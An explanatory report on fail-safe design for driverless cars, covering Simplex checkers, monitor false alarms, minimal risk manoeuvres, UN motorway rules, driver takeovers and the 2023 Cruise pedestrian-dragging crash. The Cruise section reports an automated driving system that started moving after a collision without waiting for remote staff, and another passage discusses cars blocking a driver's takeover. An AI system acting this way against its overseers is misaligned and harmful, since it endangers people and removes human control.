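A third identical channel hardly helps. If failures were independent, it would reduce the probability of all three failing to 1 in a trillion, but a bug that disables all three still occurs once in a million hours. Making the channels different is more useful. *Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of satellite and inertial navigation, which work out a vehicle's position by unrelated methods. The 1% used in this calculation may be too low for perception software, because two networks that learned from the same recordings may both have seen no overturned lorries.

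### A simple checker for a complex driver

One of the two channels can be less capable than the other. In 2001 the computer scientist Lui Sha described an architecture called *Simplex*, in which a simple program that engineers can verify supervises a complex one that they can't. The aim is to keep the simple program's safety while gaining the complex program's features (Crenshaw, 2008).

Sha's *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* explains the idea with a program that sorts lists. Suppose a new program is very fast but too complicated to prove correct, while an old one is slow but proven. A small, verified piece of software lets the fast program rearrange the items but not add, delete or change any, then reads through the result once to check that it is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead. The output is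 always correct, however badly the fast program behaves. This works because checking that a list is sorted is much easier than sorting it.

Driving has no equally quick test of whether a steering command is right. Simplex therefore checks whether the simple controller could still keep the system safe after the command. If it could, the complex controller stays in control, even if its command looks odd. Otherwise, the simple controller takes over.

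For example, a car travelling at 15 m/s whose fallback is to brake at 6 m/s² needs 15² ÷ (2 × 6), or about 19 metres, to stop. If the checker runs ten times a second, the car covers another 1.5 metres before the next check. The checker can let the car continue at this speed when the nearest obstacle is 25 metres ahead, but must brake when it is 20 metres ahead. A real checker would also allow for the delay before the brakes take effect. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) notes that engineers have to design the rule for when to brake, or its equivalent in other machines, for each use.

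Aircraft already use this approach. Sha describes the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated normal controller and a simpler secondary one based on the older 747. The normal controller is supposed to keep the aircraft within conditions the secondary one can handle. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, which keeps military jets from flying into the ground. Its fallback is a fixed manoeuvre in which the jet rolls and pulls up. A driverless car's simplest fallback is to brake, which may leave it stopped in traffic.

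Sha's guarantee holds only if faults in the complex program can't corrupt the checker or the simple controller, the simple controller runs in time, and it works despite every fault the designers have assumed. The guarantee doesn't cover any other faults.

### When the checker relies on the same perception

A driving checker also needs the positions of obstacles. If the checker and the planner both get these from the same neural network, and that network misses a lorry, the planner can choose a path straight into the lorry and the checker will approve it.

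The 2022 design by Bansal and colleagues avoids this by giving the checker its own obstacle detector, which uses geometry instead of a learned model. A lidar sends out a vertical stack of laser beams, which hit a flat road at points further and further away. A line from each point to the next is nearly level. When a beam hits an obstacle, the line turns upward, and the software marks an obstacle if the angle changes by more than 10 degrees. The checker doesn't identify the object, because the car has to avoid it whether it is a fallen mattress or a van.

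The lidar beams spread apart with distance, so a low object far away can fall between them. Bansal and colleagues worked out that the detector finds any obstacle whose height *y* and distance *x* satisfy *y* ≥ *kx* + *b*, where *k* and *b* depend on the lidar and the software settings. They knew of no comparable rule for a neural network. Their rule assumes that the beams reach the obstacle and return, which fog, dust or rain can prevent. The collision guarantee also covers only obstacles standing still or moving away, so it would not have applied to the woman crossing the road in Tempe.

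Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, tested such a checker in the CARLA simulator by making a driving model ignore a stationary obstacle. The car crashed in all ten runs without the checker and in none with it. They then moved the obstacle to the neighbouring lane, where it posed no danger. The checker had no lane positions, and only one of ten runs reached the end without an emergency stop. When the checker also received lane positions from the driving model, seven of ten runs reached the end without one.

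Another addition let the planner try to correct its path before the checker intervened. In a separate simulator, the car completed its route in 29 of 39 runs with this addition.

Using lane positions makes the checker depend on an unverified model, which designers normally forbid. Bansal and colleagues therefore worked out which information a checker can safely reuse. Suppose the checker uses data from an early processing stage that also feeds the driving model's obstacle detector. Let *f₁* be the probability that an error in the obstacle detector leads to a dangerous action, and *f₃* the probability that a fault in the early stage also misleads the checker. When both the early stage and the obstacle detector are faulty, the probability of a dangerous action is *f₁* × *f₃*. With values of 0.9 and 0.5, chosen only for illustration, that is 45%, compared with zero for a separate and reliable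 checker.

Bansal and colleagues allow the checker to use lane positions because the obstacle detector doesn't depend on them. But one dirty camera could still spoil both the lane positions and the obstacle detection, and their guarantee doesn't cover such double failures. They also assume that no sensor fails, although the driving model and the checker both use lidar. The proof therefore protects against mistakes in interpreting good data, but not against bad data that reaches both the driving model and the checker.

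### Why most alarms can be false

Most of a monitor's alarms can be false even if its error rates are low, because real failures are rare. Suppose a failure occurs in 1 of every 100,000 minutes of driving, and a monitor catches 99% of failures but raises a false alarm in 0.1% of the minutes without one. Over 10 million minutes, it catches 99 of the 100 failures and raises about 10,000 false alarms. If the car stops at every alarm, about 99% of its stops are unnecessary.

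For half of the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 100,000 failure-free minutes, a hundredth of the rate in the example. Monitors tested on recorded driving have much higher false-alarm rates. The best monitor in *TRIM*, set to catch 95% of failures, produced about 870 correct alarms and 3,900 false ones, even though failures there were thousands of times more common than in the example.

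Unnecessary stops may be acceptable if they do little harm. In the example, stopping at every alarm reduces total harm only if a warranted stop prevents more than about 100 times the harm that an unnecessary stop causes. This is probably true in a quiet car park but might not be on a fast road.

The Boeing 737 MAX shows how much harm a false alarm can do when an automatic safety function acts on it. According to AirlineRatings, the aircraft's MCAS software pushed the nose down when it was pointing too high. On 29 October 2018, a misaligned sensor on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta gave MCAS a false reading of the nose's angle to the airflow, and the plane crashed, killing all 189 people on board. Indonesian investigators found that MCAS relied too heavily on a single sensor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019). Bellamy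 (2019) reports that they also blamed gaps in pilot training and reporting, and weak oversight of the design. Comparing the sensor with a second one could have revealed that they disagreed, but not which was right.

A car could wait for a second alarm before acting. If false alarms were independent, two in a row would occur in only one in a million pairs of minutes when nothing is wrong. But a low sun that causes one false alarm is likely to cause the next, so the gain would be much smaller. A second channel helps less than expected for the same reason. Waiting also uses time that the car may need for braking.

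Matching the response to the strength of the evidence may be better. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) argues that a good monitor should make a system safer without making it less available. After a weak alarm, the car could slow down slightly and leave a larger gap, which does little harm if the alarm is false. It could reserve a stop in its lane for stronger evidence, such as a failed computer or an obstacle that two different methods have found.

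## What should the car do when it can no longer drive normally?

A car with a serious fault has roughly five options. It can brake in a straight line, stop while following its lane, move to the shoulder, drive on slowly to a safer place, or finish the trip. Options later in this list usually leave the car somewhere safer, but they require more of its equipment to be working.

| Option | What must still work | Where the car ends up |
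|---|---|---|
| Brake in a straight line | Brakes, with enough power and computing to control them | Usually in a traffic lane, but possibly outside it on a bend |
| Stop in lane | Also steering, and sensors that show the lane and the road ahead | In a traffic lane |
| Reach the shoulder | Also the motor, and sensors that show traffic beside and behind | Next to moving traffic |
| Drive on slowly to a safer place | Also navigation, and enough perception and planning for ordinary traffic at low speed | In a lay-by, refuge or car park |
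| Finish the trip | Everything the route demands, with enough in reserve for a second fault | At its destination |

The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019), an interim paper by an industry group, lists similar options, starting with the most demanding. The car can finish its trip, perhaps at lower speed or only on certain roads, if spare equipment allows it. Otherwise it should leave the driving lane and park. If it can't, it should make a controlled stop in its path.

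The international standard ISO 23793-1, *Intelligent transport systems — Minimal risk manoeuvre (MRM) for automated driving* (2024), classifies the two simplest manoeuvres as a *straight stop* (type 1) and an *in-lane stop* (type 2). Its classification also includes stops on the road shoulder, but this first part of the standard sets requirements and tests only for types 1 and 2.

The difference between the two types is clearest on a bend. A car braking from 60 km/h at 4 m/s² needs about 35 metres to stop. If the road curves with a radius of 200 metres and the car goes straight on, it stops about 3 metres to one side of its lane's path, which could put it in the next lane or against a barrier.

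Under the ISO standard, a minimal risk manoeuvre (MRM) is meant to bring the car to the safest stop it can achieve, rather than the quickest. The car may break traffic rules to do this, for example by stopping in a lane. Once the manoeuvre starts, the automated driving system (ADS) cannot return to normal driving by itself, so a false alarm that triggers an MRM has more serious consequences than a moment's braking.

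### Which parts have to keep working

A stop from 120 km/h at 4 m/s² takes about 8 seconds and 140 metres. The brakes have to work throughout, even if the fault that forced the stop is in the brakes or their power supply. In most cars with a driver, the driver can still brake with the pedal if the electronics fail. A robotaxi has nobody to press a pedal, so it needs a second way to apply the brakes, with its own power and its own source of commands.

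The spare brakes may be weaker than the main ones. If they slow the car at only 2 m/s², the same stop takes about 17 seconds and 280 metres. Such a braking system is fail-degraded, as defined earlier, and it's good enough only if the car's sensors reach far enough ahead or the car was already driving slowly enough.

To stop in its lane, the car also needs a backup for the steering, such as a second motor, and a backup for the main computer. The backup computer can be simpler than the main one, as in Safe Halt, the emergency-stop system described earlier. But it still needs working sensors to detect what is on the road ahead, and these might fail too if they share a power cable or a dirty windscreen with the sensors that have already failed.

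To move to the shoulder, the car also has to see vehicles coming up from behind, and it may have to keep driving for a minute or more until there is a gap. The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium describes a car that loses its main power supply in stop-and-go traffic and uses up its reserve battery before it reaches the side of the road. It would have been better for that car to stop earlier, while it still had power to brake. The consortium therefore wants every car to keep enough braking, steering and sensing for a controlled stop at all times, including while it attempts a safer maneuver. It also wants the car to stay still afterwards without relying on power, which could be done with a mechanical parking lock.

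The ADS can therefore make a good fail-safe stop only if the brakes, and usually the steering, power, computing and some sensors, are fail-operational or fail-degraded for long enough to complete it. If the brakes were themselves fail-safe and switched off in response to a fault, the car would keep rolling.

### More than one place to stop

A driverless car needs more than one fallback, because any single one would suit few faults. A car that could only pull onto the shoulder would have no plan after losing its steering, while one that always stopped in its lane would block traffic even when it could still reach a car park.

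Gyllenhammar and colleagues argue in *Minimal Risk Condition for Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems* that a car needs several minimal risk conditions (MRCs), ranked in order, because its equipment can degrade in many ways. They treat MRCs as part of a strategy for keeping the car inside its operational design domain (ODD) or stopping it. A narrow ODD limits what developers have to prove about the car's safety, but that proof means little if the car can leave the ODD.

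*Designing Safe Transition Phases with Minimal Risk Maneuvers of Automated Vehicles* (Karakaya, 2024) describes an example of such a hierarchy from a 2019 white paper by Wood and colleagues, from eleven companies including BMW, Intel and Volkswagen. Their hypothetical motorway system drives at up to 130 km/h. When something fails, it can ask the driver to take over, continue at no more than 80 km/h, or stop in its lane, and it can switch between these states as conditions change. Wood and colleagues count all three as minimal risk conditions. SAE's 2021 definition allows only a stopped state, so it would class driving on at 80 km/h as a degraded mode of operation rather than a minimal risk condition.

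The car also needs a rule for when to move down the hierarchy. The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium asked standards bodies to set criteria for when a car should give up on parking and stop in its path. Without such a rule, a car might give up too early and block a lane, or keep trying to park until it runs out of power.

### Lane or shoulder?

Driving to the safest stopping place can be risky enough that the car would do better to stop somewhere else. *Developing geometric criteria to ensure Minimal Risk Conditions for highly automated vehicles* (García, Camacho-Torregrosa and colleagues, 2026) describes a BSI proposal to judge the manoeuvre and the stopped state together as one "minimal risk event". The car would choose the combination with the lowest total risk.

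Suppose a car has to wait ten minutes for help. If waiting in its lane leads to one injury per 100,000 minutes, the risk of an injury during the wait is 10 ÷ 100,000, or 0.0001. The risk of waiting on the shoulder is a tenth as high, but moving there adds another risk. These numbers are invented to show the method, and the calculation ignores any risk from braking in lane.

| Choice | Risk of moving | Risk of waiting ten minutes | Total |
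|---|---|---|---|
| Stop in lane | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| Move to shoulder, sensors working | 0.00005 | 0.00001 | 0.00006 |
| Move to shoulder, sensors damaged | 0.0002 | 0.00001 | 0.00021 |

With working sensors, the shoulder is the better choice. With damaged sensors, moving there is about twice as dangerous as staying in the lane.

The answer also depends on how long the car will be stopped. Each minute on the shoulder instead of in the lane lowers the risk by 0.000009, so the damaged car would have to be stopped for about 22 minutes before this reduction outweighed the risk of moving. If help is half an hour away, even the damaged car should try to reach the shoulder. This assumes that the danger in the lane stays constant. If most of the danger comes in the first few seconds, before the drivers behind have noticed the stopped car, a short wait may be almost as dangerous as a long one,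 which strengthens the case for moving.

The car may be unable to tell whether its sensors are damaged. If stopping means a ten-minute wait in the lane, moving is better as long as its risk stays below 0.00009. If the probability that the sensors are damaged is *p*, the average risk of moving is 0.00005 + 0.00015*p*, which reaches that limit when *p* is about 27%. The car should therefore stop in its lane even if there is a 70% chance that its sensors are fine. The monitors described in the previous section cannot yet estimate this probability with much confidence.

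### The best available stop can still be a failure

Bryant Walker Smith's essay for the Stanford Center for Internet and Society describes a gap between the *attainable* minimal risk condition (MRC) of a damaged automated driving system and the *expected* MRC of a working one. The same numbers can be used to estimate the size of that gap.

In the example, the safest option for the car with damaged sensors is to stop in its lane, at a risk of 0.0001. A working ADS in the same car would have reached the shoulder, at a total risk of 0.00006. The difference, 0.00004, is the extra risk from the ADS, as in Smith's deer strike example. In his broken driveshaft example, the difference is zero because no ADS could have reached the shoulder.

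If the attainable minimal risk condition (MRC) were the only standard, the difference would always be zero. Smith wants to remove this circularity with a minimum that doesn't depend on the automated driving system (ADS). Under his proposed minimum, the car must stop outside active traffic lanes unless the road or a part of the car other than the ADS prevents it.

Smith gives the example of an ADS without an adequate backup power supply. If the main power fails, the inadequate backup explains why the car fell short but doesn't lower what the public should expect of it. The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium is more lenient and counts a stop in path as a valid MRC in cases such as a large-scale conflict between sensors. Smith would probably accept the stop as the right decision but count it as a failure of the ADS.

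His minimum applies at Level 3 too, but there the human driver is responsible for meeting it.

### The UN rules for motorways

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets rules for Level 3 cars on motorways. It covers automated lane keeping systems, which can drive at up to 130 km/h on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing directions. When such a system can't continue, it asks the driver to take over (a *transition demand*) and keeps driving in the meantime.

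| Time after the request | What happens if the driver doesn't respond |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The car begins visual and audible or physical warnings |
| 4 seconds at the latest | The warnings become stronger and include a physical one, such as vibration |
| 10 seconds at the earliest | The MRM begins and the hazard lights come on |
| About 14 seconds from 60 km/h, or 19 from 130 km/h | The car comes to rest |

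Karakaya calculated the stopping times by assuming that the MRM starts at ten seconds and the car brakes at 4 m/s², the highest rate it should normally use under the regulation. At 130 km/h, the car covers about 360 metres before the MRM begins and about another 160 metres while braking. That is too far for many emergencies, so the regulation lets the MRM begin at once after a severe failure and allows harder braking. If a collision is imminent, the car performs a separate emergency manoeuvre, with full braking if necessary.

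For a foreseeable problem, such as the end of the motorway, the car has to prompt the driver to take over early enough that it can still stop in time if the driver doesn't respond.

The regulation requires the car to stop in the place that reduces risk most under the circumstances, which could be a hard shoulder, the slowest lane or its own lane. A system that drives faster than 60 km/h must be able to change lanes during an MRM. The car may change lanes only if doing so reduces the risk, so it won't always stop on the shoulder. It normally waits at least three seconds after the MRM starts before changing lanes, and it switches from hazard lights to indicators during the lane change so that other drivers can see where it is going.

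The rules for lane changes also show why rear-facing sensors matter. If the car sees nobody behind it in the next lane, it must assume that a vehicle is just beyond the range of its sensors and approaching at 30 km/h above the speed limit or at 160 km/h, whichever is lower. It should not force that vehicle to brake harder than 3.7 m/s². On a road with a 130 km/h limit, a car that has slowed to 80 km/h would need to see about 87 metres behind it to move into a slower lane. At 60 km/h, it would need to see about 124 metres, because the assumed vehicle closes in faster. These distances allow 0.4 seconds before the other vehicle brakes and leave a half-second gap at the end.

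Slowing down can therefore make it harder to reach the shoulder. The regulation suggests matching the speed of traffic in the target lane before moving over. Moving from the slowest lane onto the hard shoulder is easier, because the car can assume that anything there is travelling at no more than 80 km/h. By the same calculation, a car at 60 km/h needs to see only about 15 metres behind it to make this move.

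These figures come from the version in force since January 2023. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a Supplement 4 to the 01 series of amendments* (2025) summarises a later change, since adopted, that restricts ordinary lane changes to roads where the car can judge and handle the speed of approaching vehicles. The summary includes no change to the ten-second wait, the braking limit or the hazard lights. The new UN rules for ADS will also apply to cars without a driver. The Korea Herald reports that they are expected to take effect in January 2027. A proposed amendment from May 2026, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), uses the same figure of 4 m/s² in connection with fallback.

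### Building better places to stop

A car's options also depend on the road. García and colleagues cite a BSI ranking of stopping places, from lowest to highest risk: designated parking areas, lay-bys, hard shoulders, soft shoulders, side roads, bus or cycle lanes, and finally a traffic lane that the car blocks completely. Weather, traffic, the shape of the road and the number of passengers can change the risk at each spot. A hard shoulder may also be too narrow, or have a barrier that leaves no room.

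García and colleagues propose two additions to motorways. An *emergency refuge lane* would run along the far side of the hard shoulder and hold several cars, with the empty shoulder separating them from the traffic. England already has emergency areas on some motorways where the shoulder opens to traffic at busy times, but García and colleagues say each has room for only one vehicle. A *safe harbour* would be a small car park away from the main road, for example in the unused space between the exit and entrance ramps of a junction.

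A safe harbour is a safer place to stop but is usually further away. A damaged car driving along the hard shoulder at 30 km/h would need four minutes to reach one 2 kilometres ahead, and its power, steering and forward sensors would have to keep working all the way. The refuge lane is a compromise for cars that can leave the traffic but shouldn't drive far.

García and colleagues tested how much room a refuge lane needs by having three people drive their own cars into a 2.7-metre-wide parking lane and stop behind a parked car. Each driver made ten runs at each target speed (10, 20 and 30 km/h). The cars had driver assistance, but the drivers did the manoeuvres themselves. The results can therefore help engineers choose the size of the lane, but they can't show whether an automated driving system with damaged sensors would manage the same manoeuvre.

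The angle of a parking space also affects how easily a car can leave. Many cars have side-facing radars in the rear bumper, which can detect crossing traffic before the car starts to reverse if the space is at right angles to the access road. In a slanted space, the car has to back out some way before the radars can detect it.

### Handing control to a human

The car can hand control to a human driver, who doesn't depend on its sensors or computers. But the driver first has to look up, work out what is happening and decide what to do. In experiments that Karakaya reviews, people looked at the road after an average of 0.6 to 0.9 seconds and had their hands on the wheel after 1.3 to 1.8 seconds. In Zhang and colleagues' 2019 meta-analysis of 129 studies, drivers took an average of 2.72 seconds to start deliberately steering or braking.

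At 130 km/h, a car covers almost 100 metres in that time. The times in the meta-analysis ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest is nearly twice the ten-second wait in the UN rules. By then, a car travelling at 130 km/h would have stopped by itself.

These figures record when people first acted, not whether they understood the situation, so a quick response isn't necessarily a good one. People took longer to respond when they had more time available, perhaps because they used the extra time to look around. Responses were also slower among people who had little experience with takeovers or were holding a phone or another device.

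To keep the driver ready, the UN rules require the car to confirm through at least two signs, such as blinking or deliberate head movements, that the driver has been available within the past 30 seconds. If it can't, it warns the driver, and if the warning continues for 15 seconds, it must ask the driver to take over. When it asks, any film or game on the car's built-in screens stops.

Most takeover experiments switched the automation off as soon as it asked for help, so the participants had to drive. When a car can perform its own MRM, the driver and the car may try to do different things. Karakaya ran four studies of this situation and found that drivers often preferred a different manoeuvre from the car's, which was the main reason they intervened. A driver might want to overtake an obstacle just as the car begins to stop behind it, or steer left while the car steers right.

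Engineers disagree about whether the driver or the car should have final control. A German government framework that Karakaya describes lets the driver override continuous automation at any time. SAE's definitions allow a Level 4 system to block a takeover if that reduces the risk of a crash. Under the UN motorway rules, the driver can normally take over during an MRM, but the car may weaken or block an input that it predicts will cause a collision. Blocking the driver is safer only if the car detects the surrounding traffic correctly, which it may not do if a damaged sensor triggered the MRM. Karakaya suggests helping the driver to decide instead, for example by showing whether the neighbouring lane is clear.

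Long periods of automation also weaken the skills and awareness a person needs to take over. Psychologists first studied this in aviation, and the crash of Air France Flight 447 shows how badly a handover can go even with professional pilots. On 1 June 2009, the Airbus A330 was flying over the Atlantic from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when its airspeed readings became unreliable. French investigators concluded in 2012 that ice crystals had probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The aircraft had three of these probes, but ice could block them all, so this was a common-cause failure.

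The autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls switched to a mode without the usual protection against a stall, in which the wings lose lift because they meet the air at too steep an angle. The pilot at the controls raised the nose, and the aircraft climbed, slowed and stalled. The crew never recognised the stall, although a warning sounded for much of the time. Less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, the aircraft hit the ocean, killing all 228 people on board.

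Taken by itself, the autopilot failed safely, because it stopped acting on readings it couldn't trust. But the safety of the aircraft then depended on two surprised pilots. The airspeed readings recovered within about a minute, and holding the previous nose angle and engine power would probably have kept the aircraft close to level flight until then. Unlike an aircraft, a car can stop and wait. The UN motorway rules therefore require the system to keep driving while it asks for help, and then to stop the car if nobody responds.

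## How did a safety manoeuvre injure a pedestrian in San Francisco in 2023?

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her too and stopped with her underneath. It then began a minimal risk manoeuvre (MRM) to get out of traffic, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres). She survived with severe injuries.

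Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine its dealings with regulators and the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical causes of the crash. Cruise (2024) published both reports, with parts of Exponent's blacked out. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Philip Koopman (2024), a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, combined the two reports' timelines and added safety lessons that neither firm was hired to look for.

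Cruise paid for both investigations, and Stanford CIS (2024) describes Exponent as known for working with defendants. Koopman advises readers to assume that the reports show Cruise in the best possible light, so the findings that count against Cruise are more credible than those that excuse it.

### The first impact

The robotaxi and a Nissan were waiting side by side at a red light, and both moved off when it turned green. The pedestrian then stepped into the crosswalk on the far side of the junction, against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She crossed the robotaxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her without braking first, and its driver later fled.

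The times below count from the moment the robotaxi hit her.

| Seconds | What happened | Robotaxi's speed (mph) |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | She steps into the crosswalk | 5.5 |
| −5.3 | She leaves the robotaxi's lane | 13.5 |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph | 17.6 |
| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane | 18.4 |
| −0.25 | The automated driving system (ADS) starts to brake and steer | 19.1 |
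| 0 | The robotaxi hits her | 18.6 |
| 1.78 | The robotaxi stops | 0 |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, dragging her | Rising to at most 7.7 |
| 5.8 | A check on the wheels triggers another stop | At most 7.7 |
| 8.8 | The robotaxi stops for good | 0 |

The ADS had tracked the pedestrian for about 35 seconds before the Nissan hit her. It predicted paths for her and the Nissan, and nearly two seconds before the impact, those paths indicated a possible collision. But Exponent found that the ADS did not account for a collision between the two. It checked only for conflicts with the robotaxi's own path and kept accelerating.

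Exponent calculated that the robotaxi could have avoided the pedestrian completely if it had started braking 0.78 seconds before impact, when she landed 21.5 feet ahead of it. The ADS sent its first braking command about half a second later, and the car had slowed by only 0.5 mph when it hit her. Exponent judged that a human driver, who would need at least 1.1 seconds to react, would probably have hit her as well.

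The Nissan hit the pedestrian 2.9 seconds before the robotaxi did, which by Exponent's braking calculation left the ADS about 2.1 seconds to start braking. Exponent also suggests that the robotaxi's collision with her might have been unavoidable even if the ADS had reacted to the Nissan hitting her, but this is hard to reconcile with that calculation.

Koopman argues that the robotaxi should have slowed down even earlier. While the pedestrian was crossing its lane, the robotaxi sped up by 8 mph because the ADS predicted that she would be out of the way in time. She was, but the higher speed left less time to respond when she came back. California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk, and Koopman thinks the robotaxi may have broken that law.

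### From a stop to a pull-over

The robotaxi could still have limited the harm by staying where it was. Cruise's collision software chose between staying put and pulling over by estimating how serious a collision was, based on what the car had hit and whether the impact was at the front, the rear or one side. It treated anything that wasn't a motor vehicle as a possible person.

The software wrongly classified the pedestrian's collision with the car as a side impact. This triggered an "outermost lane stop", in which the car moves to the edge of the road before it stops. The impact was actually frontal, and the software should have triggered an emergency stop.

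The mistake came from an error in the pedestrian's tracked position. The software worked out where an impact had occurred from the ADS's last estimate of the object's position, and the ADS had tracked her only intermittently since the Nissan hit her. Just before the robotaxi reached her, its own body hid most of her from its lidar, leaving only a raised leg, bent out towards the next lane, in view. The ADS had also stopped classifying her as a pedestrian, but Exponent found that this did not affect the decision to pull over, because the software treated unidentified objects as possible people.

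The map also contained an error. The robotaxi was already in the outermost lane, so it did not need to move even for an outermost lane stop. But the map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the ADS rejected the spot and set off to find another. With a correct map, the mistake about the side impact might have done no harm. Koopman replies that maps will always contain some errors, so a car's response to a collision must be safe despite them.

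The robotaxi sent a request to Cruise's remote assistance centre in Arizona but began to move about a twentieth of a second after stopping, without waiting for help. Remote staff connected to its video and sound within five seconds of the impact, when the car was already dragging the pedestrian. According to Cruise's notes, one of them saw the pedestrian "flung onto hood" and another saw the car already pulling over. Quinn Emanuel could not interview either of them to confirm this.

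Even then, the car had evidence that something was wrong. Its left front wheel had run over her, which set off the anti-lock brakes. A camera on the left side captured her feet and lower legs from the impact until the final stop. The ADS briefly detected her legs but neither classified nor tracked them. Koopman infers that its training data contained no pictures of legs sticking out from under the car.

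A check meant for a different problem ended the dragging. Her body resisted the car's movement, and the left rear wheel turned by a different amount from the others. When the difference had built up enough, the ADS determined that the car could no longer move accurately and ordered a stop. The stop took three seconds from a speed of at most 7.7 mph, though Exponent calls it "immediate". Braking at 4 m/s², the normal limit in the UN motorway rules, would have taken less than one second.

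Without that check, the robotaxi might have gone much further. According to Quinn Emanuel's report, Cruise programmed its cars to look for a safe place to stop for up to 100 feet or one full block.

Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the crash. The robotaxi had flagged one camera for recalibration that morning, but technicians had recalibrated it and confirmed that the problem was gone. Apart from the map error, the causes were functional insufficiencies. The ADS in Tempe had a similar weakness, because it discarded a pedestrian's earlier positions whenever it relabelled her. In San Francisco, the ADS had recently tracked a person a few feet away, then lost her and hit something it could not identify, but it had no rule that combined those facts to keep the car still.

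### Should the car have waited for a person?

At a meeting the day after the crash, Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, reportedly called it an extremely rare "edge case". He and the chief operating officer decided to keep the fleet on the road because they thought its overall safety record did not justify a shutdown. Cruise also stressed that the Nissan's driver had caused the accident.

Such crashes were probably rare. Fortune (2023) reports Cruise's estimate that, without a software update, a similar crash with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. A fleet of 950 cars, the number Cruise later recalled, would have one about every three and a half months at the higher rate, or every three years at the lower one, if each car drove 100 miles a day. The crashes would become more frequent as the fleet grew.

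Koopman (2024), in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*, also rejects the argument about the Nissan. Its driver started the chain of events but had no part in the robotaxi's decision to move again. Exponent's comparison with human drivers helps Cruise on the first impact but counts against it on that decision. Exponent concluded that an attentive driver would have noticed an impact and investigated before driving on.

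Koopman proposes that after a collision, a car should not move until it is unambiguous where every vulnerable person nearby is, including anyone who might be underneath it. If the car has lost track of someone, it should stay still until a person has assessed the scene. In San Francisco, the ADS braked on the assumption that the unidentified object might be a person, but after hitting the object, it drove on by itself. Koopman considers this a poor approach to safety.

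Waiting can also be dangerous, because a car stopped in its lane may cause another collision or block an emergency vehicle. Koopman suggests that Cruise may have programmed quick pull-overs because the public and city officials had criticised it for leaving stranded cars in the road. This is a guess, since the only aim given in the readable parts of Exponent's report is to reach a minimal risk condition (MRC) away from traffic. But it is plausible, because the city's emergency services had complained dozens of times about blocked roads and disrupted emergency scenes.

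Using the invented figures from the earlier comparison of lane and shoulder, the risk of an injury during a one-minute wait in the lane is 1 in 100,000. Moving at once is better only if it is less likely than that to injure someone. Even if the first minute is 100 times as dangerous as an average one, the limit is 1 in 1,000. After a car hits something that may be a person, it would take very good evidence that nobody is in its way to show that the risk of moving is that low.

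The case for waiting is weaker after a minor bump. Software that treats every unidentified object as a possible person would also make a car wait after hitting a rubbish bin. Operators could keep those waits short by having enough remote staff and giving them a clear view of the scene, including the space close to the car.

A person can also misjudge what happened. Notes from a Cruise meeting record that remote staff had described the San Francisco crash as a "minor collision", and Cruise at first gave it a low severity rating. Neither report explains why. Koopman points out that Cruise apparently never alerted the emergency services, and that a bystander called them. Waiting for remote staff would have prevented the dragging only if they had recognised that the pedestrian was trapped and kept the car still. When rescuers arrived, they asked the remote staff to keep the car still while they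 freed her.

Koopman also argues that Cruise removed its human safety drivers too early. A safety driver would probably have felt the impact and stopped the car from moving again. Keeping a driver in the car would have been a more reliable safeguard than a video link, though a car that needs a safety driver isn't driverless.

### The recall and what it changed

In November 2023, Cruise recalled the collision software in 950 vehicles. *ADS Software May Improperly Respond After a Crash* (2023), by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety, describes the defect. After a crash, the software could make a car try to reach the side of the road, and the extra movement could injure someone or cause another crash. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) estimated that all 950 vehicles had the defect.

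Cruise's remedy was a software update, which it first sent to test cars with human supervisors. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), Cruise said an updated car would have stayed still on 2 October. Cruise described the recall as a change to what its cars did after a collision, so the update did not address the failure to anticipate that the Nissan would hit the pedestrian.

Cruise's handling of the aftermath arguably hurt the company more than the crash did. By the next morning, more than 100 employees knew about the dragging. Cruise met state and federal regulators that day and played, or tried to play, a video of the dragging, but did not mention it. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, though it did not find that anyone had intended to mislead them. California suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October. Axios' *Cruise "deeply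 remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that Vogt resigned, nine executives lost their jobs and Cruise laid off 24% of its employees. By January 2025, NHTSA recorded that Cruise had ceased operations.

A Zoox robotaxi created a similar hazard in San Francisco in May 2025. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) describes how someone on an electric scooter ran into the robotaxi, which was stopped and empty, and fell beside it. The robotaxi then started to move, but stopped without touching the rider. Carrier Management (2025) reports that Zoox recalled 270 vehicles to improve how they track nearby pedestrians and to keep the vehicles from moving when someone is close. The software change applies part of Koopman's rule, but it still depends on the car detecting the person, which Cruise's robotaxi failed to do.

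## What dangers does a stopped driverless car create?

If Cruise's robotaxi had stayed where it first stopped in October 2023, it would not have dragged the pedestrian. But a car stopped in a traffic lane can also cause harm. Drivers may run into it, or swerve around it and hit someone else. It may hold up an ambulance or a fire engine, or leave its passengers somewhere they can't safely get out.

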